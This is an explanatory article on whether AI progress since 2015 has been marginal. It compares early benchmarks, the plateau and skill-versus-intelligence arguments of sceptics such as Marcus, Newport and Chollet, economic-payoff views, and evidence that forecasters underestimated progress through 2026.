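# Has AI Progress Since 2015 Been Marginal? The Sceptical Claims and the Evidence

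## What the dispute is about, and what AI could do in 2015

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as identifying what a photograph shows or answering a question in ordinary English. In 2015, separate programs did these jobs. By late 2026, a single chatbot could do both and much more. Researchers and writers disagree over how much progress this represents. Some critics hold that AI has improved little since 2015, or that its gains are limited to test scores, trained skills and demonstrations. Their opponents hold that progress has been large, and faster than forecasters expected. Part of the dispute is about facts, but much of it arises because people measure different things from different starting points and use the same word, "marginal", for the results.

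A general-purpose AI system can handle many kinds of task from ordinary instructions, without being rebuilt for each one. Today's chatbots are the familiar example. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to finish a task, for example writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. Researchers in 2016 also used "conversational agent" for phone assistants such as Siri, which were a different and much more limited kind of system.

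Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them.

### What "marginal" leaves open

"Marginal" is a relative term, so people can check a claim that an improvement is marginal only if the speaker gives a measure, a starting point and some idea of how much improvement to expect.

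ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition benchmark of the period, is one example. For each photograph, a system chooses five labels from a list of 1,000 categories, and it makes an error if the correct label is not among the five. The winner of the 2014 contest had an error rate of 6.66% on the test images. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that won the next year's contest with 3.57%. Accuracy rose by about three points, from 93.34% to 96.43%, while errors fell by 46%, from 666 to 357 per 10,000 photographs. Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who had to correct every error would have about half as much work, while a casual user might not notice the change.

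Anyone who had expected added depth to stop helping would also have learned much more from this result than "three points" suggests. Before this work, adding layers to a network eventually made it worse, even on its training images. In the experiments of He and colleagues, an ordinary 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one. They fixed this by carrying the input of each small group of layers around the group and adding it back to the output. The layers then had to learn only a correction, or "residual", and could learn to do nothing where no correction would help. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one by 2.8 points, and networks kept improving up to 152 layers. The winning entry combined six networks of different depths.

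The starting point left later systems at most 3.57 percentage points to gain on that test, and probably fewer. *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, a 2017 survey, suggested that an error rate of 3.6% was already about the limit, because some "correct" labels name a tiny detail or something in the background, and a system that misses those may only be failing to guess an annotator's taste. Flat ImageNet scores after 2015 are therefore weak evidence that AI progress stopped.

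A graph's scale can also make progress look better than it is. In 2022 researchers from Google, Stanford and elsewhere argued that language models gain new abilities once they have enough parameters, and published graphs on which accuracy seemed to rise sharply. Mind Matters (2025), a news and commentary site, called the acceleration an illusion because the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each step along it multiplied the number of parameters. The arithmetic is sound. If a score grows as the square root of the number of parameters, each added parameter raises it by less than the one before, but the curve still bends upward on a logarithmic axis because every hundredfold increase in parameters multiplies the score by ten. The bend therefore proves neither that progress accelerated nor that the gains were small.

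*Unstable Intelligence*, an article in the *Rutgers Business Review*, reports that chatbot accuracy on a set of hypotheses "improved only marginally", from 76.5% with a 2024 model to 80% with a 2025 one. The measure and starting point are clear, but the comparison covers about a year. Judging progress since 2015 requires a figure for that year, and it is hard to name a 2015 system that could have taken the test.

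### Images, conversation, school science and pronouns

Image recognition was the field's best-known success, and by one measure machines had already passed people. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' 2014 account, reports tests on two trained annotators, whose error rates were 5.1% and about 12%. The commonly quoted "human level" was the 5.1%, which came from one person who had practised on the benchmark's images. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a machine error rate of 4.94%, but warned that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general.

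AI was still poor at conversation in 2015. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a network on about 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict each line from the one before it. The network is recognisably an ancestor of today's chatbots, since nobody wrote rules for it and everything it could do came from predicting text. It answered that a cat has four legs, a spider three and a centipede eight. It gave four for two plus two, but "seventy-two" for ten minus two. When asked repeatedly to define morality, it replied at one point, "you're not a cop". It was also inconsistent about itself, answering "lawyer" when asked its job and "doctor" when asked what it did.

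Vinyals and Le's network was good for its time. They put 200 questions to it and to CleverBot, a popular chatbot that they describe as rule-based. Four people judged the answers, and a verdict counted when three of them agreed. The judges preferred the network on 97 questions, just under half, and CleverBot on 60. They tied the two on 20 and reached no agreement on 23. CleverBot could get simple questions wrong. It said, for example, that a yellow car was brown. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that their network's replies were short and often unsatisfying, that it had no consistent personality, and that it was trained to predict the next line, which is not why people hold conversations. A second network, trained separately on chats from a computer helpdesk, did better within its one subject and could talk a user through a failed remote login. In January 2017, *Generating High-Quality and Informative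 Conversation Responses with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* still called general-purpose conversation "a challenging problem".

School science tests give a firmer number because their answers are right or wrong. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest that ran from October 2015 to February 2016 on multiple-choice questions for eighth-graders, who are about thirteen. About 780 teams took part, and 170 submitted a final system. The organisers hid the 2,583 real test questions among thousands of artificial ones to stop anyone from answering by hand. The best entry scored 59.31%.

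How good that was depends on the starting point. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average, but an ordinary keyword search over Wikipedia got 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, estimated that text search alone accounted for as much as 55% in his own system. Much of the remainder came from the form of the questions, such as the length of an answer or the presence of an option like "none of the above". The system could look up how many chromosomes a human cell has, but all three top entries failed a question on what scientists can learn about the planet's history from earthquakes. One of its wrong options, that the dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago, is true but doesn't answer the question. Schoenick and colleagues concluded that no existing system could get past the surface of the text to its meaning.

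The most discouraging result of the period came from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test designed to catch this weakness. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. People hardly notice the ambiguity, but grammar doesn't resolve it, so a system seems to need some knowledge of trophies and suitcases.

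*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports on the challenge's only contest, held in July 2016. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published books, and the second was to use true Winograd schemas, but no entrant reached it. Accounts of the contest usually give the best score as 58%, which is the score (58.33%) after the organisers corrected unexpected punctuation in their input files. In the original run, the best systems got 29 of the 60 problems right, or 48.33%. Human subjects scored above 90%.

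Chance on this test was below one half, because some pronouns had three or more candidates. Liu, Jiang and colleagues, who submitted the best entry, put it at 45%, or 27 of the 60 questions, in *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016). Their corrected score was 35, eight more than expected from guessing. On a test this short, a guesser's score would commonly vary by about four questions either way, so their uncorrected score of 29 is indistinguishable from luck. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published practice examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones.

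People already disagreed about what winning the Winograd Schema Challenge would prove. Charlie Ortiz, one of the organisers, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that a convincing winner would have demonstrated a significant amount of commonsense knowledge. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to Ernest Davis in 2011 predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of puzzle without making progress on understanding. Systems had beaten the test by 2019, and Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had organised the contest, agreed with Hofstadter. Some of the people involved perhaps changed their standard after the test was beaten, but Hofstadter had stated his objection eight years earlier.

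### What a phone could do

Most people encountered AI in 2015 through a voice assistant: Apple's Siri, Google Now, Microsoft's Cortana or Samsung's S Voice. These assistants recognised speech well but did nearly everything after that poorly. *How Good Are Mobile Virtual Assistants?* (Mertz, 2016) tested the mid-2015 versions of six assistants in German and English. Google Now scored highest on speech recognition, with 88% of the available points, and lowest on conversation, with 2 out of 42. Siri had the highest overall score, at 65.8%.

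Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016), in *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health*, found the same gap in responses to health concerns, where it mattered more. They spoke nine simple statements and questions to assistants on 68 phones, and every assistant could repeat the words back exactly. Yet one of S Voice's replies to "My head hurts" was "It's on your shoulders." When told "I am having a heart attack", Google Now, S Voice and Cortana did not recognise the problem. Siri referred the user to emergency services, but it did the same for a sore foot.

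Regular users had adapted their speech to the assistant instead of giving it ordinary instructions. In *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users between November 2014 and February 2015 and found that they mostly checked the weather and set reminders. All of them had learned to drop colloquial phrases, and often everything but the keywords, until the assistant did what they wanted.

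### Strong narrow systems, and no general one

In 2015, machines could sort photographs about as well as a practised person, and within months one could beat a champion at the board game Go. No system was general-purpose. For example, the residual network could not answer a question, and the program that won the science contest could not chat. Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that the famous successes, in chess, on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then in Go, all came in well-defined domains and showed nothing like general intelligence.

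This is why the choice of task largely decides how much progress the decade seems to show. ImageNet scores had only a few points left to gain in 2015, while open conversation started from a program that contradicted itself about its own profession. No single system could do all of these jobs on request, so progress towards one starts from zero and can't be expressed as a percentage gain. A sceptic can also fairly choose tasks that show less progress. As late as 2022, Kocijan and colleagues described robots as extremely limited in their understanding of the world around them, and the decade's progress will look much smaller if measured by household robots than by chatbots. Any of these choices can be honest if the person making it states the task and how much room there was to improve.

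### From 2015 to late 2026

The film-subtitle chatbot appeared in June 2015 and the residual network that December. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in July the Winograd contest ended without a winner. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models since. By 2019 systems built on such models had succeeded at Winograd schemas and, as *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports, at an eighth-grade science exam much like the one every entrant had failed three years before. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could take on many tasks from a written prompt, followed by ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. What came next is part of the dispute. Newport argues in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that making models bigger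 had begun to bring diminishing returns, and that from about autumn 2024 the companies turned to post-training, the further training of an existing model on particular kinds of task. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Agents that write and run code came into wide use during 2025, and by late 2026 developers were running them individually and in large teams.

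## Three sceptical claims about the decade

Sceptics about AI progress make three different claims. The plateau claim is that the systems have stopped improving much. The skill claim is that the systems have gained many skills but have not become more intelligent. The payoff claim is that test results have improved but little of the world's work has changed.

A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. A chatbot could improve every month while employers found no use for it, and a system could transform office work without being able to learn a card game from a few examples, as a child can. Evidence against one claim may therefore not count against the other two, and a debater who switches between them will seem to have an answer to every objection.

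The best-known published sceptics also make narrower claims than "AI has hardly improved since 2015". They write about a year or two, one persistent weakness, or the economy.

### The plateau argument of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said using it was like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Many users disagreed, and so did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In *GPT-5*, an essay he posted two days after the release, Marcus called the model barely better than one a competitor had released the month before.

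In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist and New Yorker writer Cal Newport made the fuller case that month. He starts with how the earlier leaps came about. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that error in pre-training, the text-prediction stage, fell predictably as models grew. GPT-3 and GPT-4 then turned out much better than their predecessors, and the companies expected the next increase in size to bring another leap. By autumn 2024 OpenAI had a new model, code-named Orion, but The Information reported that it improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 specialised chips, but the model was not clearly better than its competitors' models.

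The companies therefore turned to post-training. Newport compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it, and tuning cannot turn a family saloon into a Ferrari. He concluded that further progress would be gradual and patchy, because the leaps had come from pre-training, which now brought diminishing returns, and post-training improved only the tasks it targeted. He still expected programming and academia to change dramatically and a few occupations, such as voice acting, nearly to disappear.

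Kaplan and colleagues' law had diminishing returns built in from the start. They found that prediction error falls in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power of about −0.076. A model ten times larger therefore makes about 16% less error, and the next 16% takes another tenfold increase. A graph of error against size flattens out, although Newport describes the curve as resembling a hockey stick. Supporters of scaling were betting that each tenfold increase would keep producing a similar reduction in error, and that these reductions would keep bringing new abilities. A plateau requires one of those bets to fail, and a disappointing product doesn't show which one did.

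GPT-5 is weak evidence on either bet. Newport himself describes it as more an attempt to refine and combine recent post-trained products than a new model, and because it was not a large increase in scale, it can't show what one would have done. Orion and Grok 3 are better tests. But Orion did outperform earlier models, and Grok 3's failure to beat other companies' systems may reflect xAI's data or methods as much as the limits of scale.

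Marcus compares GPT-5 with the previous month's model, but judging two years of progress requires comparing it with GPT-4. OpenAI released o1, o3 and several other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so regular users saw the improvement gradually.

Marcus's claim about kinds of error is better supported. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess, made mistakes about how the parts of a pictured object fit together, and made things up. Marcus traces such failures to a weakness he described in 1998, when he showed that the neural networks of the time could not reliably extend a general rule beyond the range of their training examples. He found support in an Arizona State University study, published that week, which called step-by-step machine reasoning "a brittle mirage". The study used small models trained from scratch on artificial puzzles, so its result applies to GPT-5 only by analogy, although Marcus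 described it as a finding about the latest and greatest models.

He concluded that scaling alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide variety of tasks. However, he summed up the state of the field as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others."

Both writers also assume that progress up to 2023 was large, so citing them to show that AI has barely improved since 2015 misrepresents their views. Marcus notes that people widely saw GPT-3 as a radical advance on GPT-2, and GPT-4 as another on GPT-3. Newport thinks GPT-4's lead was obvious without a bar chart. He does use the word "marginally" in the summary on his own website, but only to compare GPT-5 with the models just before it, for some uses.

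Some people would have welcomed a plateau. An article in The Conversation (2025) suggested that GPT-5 might end the trend towards ever more complicated models that nobody can understand, and create a chance to build AI that engineers can control.

### Where the plateau writers stood in 2026

By spring 2026 Marcus was impressed enough by Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, to title a piece about it *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He denies that scaling deserves the credit. Leaked source code showed that the product contains a 3,167-line component full of explicit if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus sees this as the "neurosymbolic" approach he has recommended for 25 years, which combines neural networks with hand-written logic.

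The leak shows that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional programming, but not how much of the improvement came from it. To find out, someone would have to run the same program with an older language model, and Marcus reports no such test. Either way, he no longer describes new releases as merely incremental.

Newport's position has shifted too. In August 2025 he asked whether AI might stay about as good as it was for a while. In *Is AI About to "Eat Everything"?*, a podcast episode from the following May, Newport (2026) discusses a well-known chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The chart shows a steep rise in the length of task, measured in human working time, that the best systems can complete. Newport accepts that AI has improved rapidly at programming, which he attributes to post-training focused on programming tools, but he denies that the chart shows a general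 advance. His newer view, that AI has improved quickly but only in the areas developers focused on, is closer to the skill claim than to the claim of a plateau.

The premise about scaling still has supporters. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) says that the November 2026 report from AI100, Stanford University's century-long study of the field, found that scaling is hitting limits. Even if it is, improvement need not stop, because on Marcus's own account the biggest recent advance did not come from scaling.

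### Skill without intelligence

A pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, distinguished skill from intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency depends on how much the system already knew, how much practice it needed, and how far the task differed from anything in that practice. In Chollet's formula, each task contributes roughly the difficulty of the generalisation divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, and the system's intelligence is a weighted average over many tasks.

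If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at a game, one after 100 practice matches and the other after 100,000, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. Real systems have tended to need a lot of practice, like the second. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached top human level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of continuous play, and AlphaStar then practised for far longer against copies of itself.

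On this view, developers can make a system more skilled by training it on more data. Chollet has argued that companies do this deliberately, by paying people to write training examples that cover questions users have found a chatbot gets wrong. The chatbot then looks cleverer, he argues, but is no better at handling unfamiliar questions.

Other sceptics argue that a system able to handle only variations on its training data would fail as a scientist, a journalist or a manager, however well it did on tests. Work is full of situations that nobody has met before. Benchmarks could miss this failure, they say, because researchers build most of them to compare language models with one another and so have little reason to publish one on which every model scores zero. Software also usually has to mark the answers, which excludes most of what people do at work.

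One sceptic of this kind, who used ChatGPT every day, mainly for search, said in autumn 2025 that the progress was impressive for a consumer product but not particularly impressive for a precursor to AGI. The two judgements are compatible, so enthusiasts who give examples of chatbots being useful often fail to persuade, because the sceptic was asking how chatbots learn.

The complaint about benchmarks is only partly right, and Chollet is an exception to it. He published ARC alongside his definition, as a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines, and language models did badly on it for years. His case rested on the ability to adapt to new tasks. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC in December 2024, he conceded that it could adapt in a way that earlier GPT models could not, but denied that it was AGI.

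Automatically marked tasks can also require more than memory, because a computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody has written before. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison 2026). He called this a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions of generative AI "one of these days". In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. The daily ChatGPT user had said that a model would count as having a novel idea if it could read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs.

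Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but disputes what it means for AI. He points out that Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on its library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics, which hundreds if not thousands of people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like Lean and its library. Marcus compares the proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which people expected to change the world but which led to little outside chess.

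The point about Lean is serious because it gives a reason to expect slower progress where no program can check the answer. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model, and Marcus had praised a programming agent built on it only months before.

Still, neither result settles Chollet's question. A new proof is evidence of generalisation, which is the numerator of his fraction. The denominator includes experience, and a model trained on a large part of the world's published mathematics has had more of that than any mathematician. Such a system could solve problems that everyone had failed to solve and still be a very inefficient learner.

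Whether the inefficiency matters depends on what the system is for. People who think it matters little point out that software is faster and cheaper than a person and can read every paper in a field, so it might take over a job without learning it as a person would. Chollet's distinction is decisive for someone trying to define intelligence, but an employer may not care, at least while the tasks stay close enough to what the model has already seen.

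### Better tests, much the same work

The most developed version of the payoff claim comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. This version does not depend on AI being bad at anything. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They use the word to reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

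Narayanan describes the framework as a causal model of how AI capabilities come to affect the economy and society. Researchers invent a method, and companies turn it into products. People then have to adopt the products, and organisations and laws have to adjust to them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference that July, illustrates this with the history of electricity. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and workflow around many small motors. Benchmark scores measure only the early stages. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the models improve fast.

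They have been careful to separate this from the plateau claim. A month after GPT-5 was released, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers might have misunderstood the thesis if they had come round to it because the model disappointed them. In the 2026 keynote Narayanan said, "We're not AI skeptics", compared AI in scale to the industrial revolution, and acknowledged that its abilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly. He and Kapoor belong in a discussion of scepticism mainly because other people cite them in such discussions.

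They also doubt that anyone can work out a technology's social effects from its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened by 2025.

Others make the payoff claim with less theory. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI, robots and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every New Year since. He often points to the long gap between a demonstration and a reliable product. The economist Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. According to Constantin's headline, the AI100 report found that AI "is not yet paying its way".

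By late 2026, Marcus had shifted most of his case to this argument. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, allows that the systems may be improving but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested. The Claude 5.5 models alone reportedly cost $10 billion to develop, and price competition leaves little room for profit. He also admits that he was wrong to expect the high valuations to end much sooner. Part of his evidence is a fall in share prices, including a 29% drop in six months for the chipmaker Nvidia. But share prices also depend on investors' expectations, so they can fall even when the technology works, as British railway shares did in the late 1840s.

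In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its test suite. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the results. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, but did worse on those that called for judgement than on programming. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The report attributes these weaknesses to companies training models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in programming and mathematics because software can check the answer, but is much harder elsewhere.

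If the payoff is slow because the systems lack judgement, reorganising firms won't help until the systems improve. Narayanan and Kapoor instead attribute a slow payoff to institutions, in which case firms will catch up with the technology in time.

### Who says it of the whole decade

Some sceptical claims cover long periods, but they are narrower than they first appear. Marcus's claim covers 27 years, from 1998 to 2025, but concerns a single weakness. Some people who doubt that AGI is near list problems that researchers would first have to solve, such as planning at several levels of detail, learning continuously, learning from few examples, and reliability. They hold that language models have made no progress on any of these. This comes closest to "hardly any progress in a decade", but it is a claim about foundations, and people who hold it can still find chatbots useful. The claim is also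 too strong, because their lists usually include generalisation, where even Chollet saw a real advance in o3.

People sometimes cite Robin Hanson's informal polls for the broader claim. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, began around 2012 to ask experienced researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, and most saw no acceleration. At a constant rate, reaching human-level ability would take roughly another 180 to 380 years.

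These polls provide little evidence about the decade after 2015, because most of the twenty years the researchers were judging had already passed by then. Hanson asked only a dozen or so people, and they had to express progress as a fraction of a distance nobody knew how to measure. He also asked about each subfield separately, while the main development since has been single systems that work across many subfields.

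Roberto Pieraccini, who has worked on speech technology for decades, is more typical of the critics of 2026. In the 1990s he was one of many who promised that natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. He calls large language models "one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing" and says the technology is improving every month. He objects to the beliefs around it, such as the belief that dividing a task among many cooperating agents makes a system more capable. In his own experiments with travel booking, a single agent did as well as several when both had the same computing power.

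### What would count against each claim

The writers who described a plateau in August 2025 made a testable forecast about the next few years. Newport expected steady but gradual advances. That forecast has already failed in mathematics and programming, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis fifteen months later was not a gradual advance and, by Marcus's own estimate, neither was Claude Code. The forecast could still hold elsewhere, but it would be evidence against it if a model made large gains on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, including tasks of judgement like METR's. Companies can test the premise about scaling more directly by checking whether larger pre-training runs still reduce prediction error by as much as the earlier trend implies.

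A system would refute the skill claim if it learned an unfamiliar kind of task from about as few examples as a person needs, on problems that the testers had kept secret from its developers. High scores on familiar kinds of test can't refute it. Marcus's remarks on the Riemann proof suggest another test that is easier to recognise, a comparable result in biology, business or robotics, where no proof checker can catch mistakes. Sceptics who want to be fair should name the task beforehand, since they can always call a success special-purpose afterwards.

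The evidence against those who see no payoff would be firms that produce clearly more with AI than similar firms do without it, and customers who keep paying once prices cover the full cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such gains eventually, so the evidence against their view would be gains that came quickly. Narayanan holds that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. A jump in capability that transformed hospitals, courts and schools within a year or two would show that he was wrong. He makes one explicit exception, for a break with past patterns such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. Newsroom America mentions a METR study, also from November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A doubling is not necessarily the break he has in mind, but figures like this could show whether one is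 under way.

Weak AI systems and slow institutions would both produce slow growth in national productivity, so slow growth doesn't show which is the cause. Firms that have already reorganised their work around AI are better evidence, because their gains should be large if institutions were the obstacle and small if the systems still can't do the work.

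## The case that progress was large and faster than forecast

People who think AI has progressed a great deal since 2015 point to what the systems can do and to how inaccurate the forecasts were. A single chatbot now does jobs that required separate programs in 2015, and others that no program could do then. Test scores, use and revenue have risen together. AI forecasters, including some with excellent records on other subjects, mostly expected less progress than occurred. The evidence from forecasts is the easiest to check because it includes dates and numbers, but sceptics can cite many failed predictions in response.

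### One program for many jobs

A 2026 chatbot can read a photograph of a homework sheet, work through the questions and write a short program to check the arithmetic, without anyone rebuilding it between tasks.

People who stress this change talk about thresholds instead of percentages. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions. The later InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 could act on a plain request without first seeing examples, which made ChatGPT possible. The article accepts that each threshold leaves less new territory to open up, so later steps will tend to look smaller. That may explain some of the disappointment with GPT-5, although a real slowdown would have looked much the same to users.

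The argument from breadth has another limit, which 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* acknowledges, though it is on the optimists' side. Training models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well to almost everything people asked of them. Companies hoped that training on maths and programming, where software can check the answer, would carry over to messier work in the same way. During 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening. Breadth is therefore a strong argument about the whole decade, which began without any general-purpose system, but it doesn't answer Newport well, because his complaint is about the period since late 2024.

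Measures of AI progress that rise together may not be independent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers five benchmarks, in maths, programming, machine-learning research, cybersecurity and ordinary computer use, and notes that their scores are strongly correlated across models. One underlying ability may drive them all. That would make the systems general in an interesting sense, but it would also make five rising scores closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to five. Revenue is more independent, because customers can ignore benchmarks, but it depends on prices, and a company can sell below cost.

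### Forecasts that were too low

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Eighteen months later, Todd (2026) reviewed his numbers in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that they were too low.

Todd's best evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting political events). In August 2025 he forecast that the best system would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a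 set of competitive programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, and a system had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd traces his misses to two errors of extrapolation. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like at low scores. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the next step of the same size takes a system from 10% to 20%, and he had been thinking of something like 12%. (The rule has to break down near the top of the scale, where no score can double.)

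An older set of forecasts, made before ChatGPT's release, underestimated progress by more. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these predictions with what happened. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Scores on three benchmarks, covering competition maths, general knowledge and reading comprehension, were also higher than expected. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

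A sceptic could reply that a 2.3% chance comes up about once in 43 times. If the four questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur. But the questions were closely related, since one better language model raises the score on all of them, so a single large misjudgement of how fast such models would improve could explain all four errors. General caution about technology doesn't explain that misjudgement, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024 when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50.

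The gap between forecasts and results was widest in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. In September 2026 AI produced a computer-checked proof for one of them, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Few people predicted such progress. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt did in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% probability by 2040 on an easier question, which also counted substantial help from AI.

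The 2054 date is less precise than it looks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents to earlier surveys in the series gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and both steps required judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for machines that match people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and that different wordings of a question produce substantially different dates. A median of 2054 also puts half the probability on earlier years. These caveats don't come close to explaining a gap of 28 years, especially as such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the forecast dates earlier.

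In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a long-standing AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that by December the best system would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, METR put a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra decided her forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The February result doesn't refute her forecast for December, and METR's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because its test had too few sufficiently hard tasks. Her revision is an informed judgement about where the trend was heading, so it deserves less weight than the forecasts that results have already exceeded.

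### Forecasters who expected fast progress

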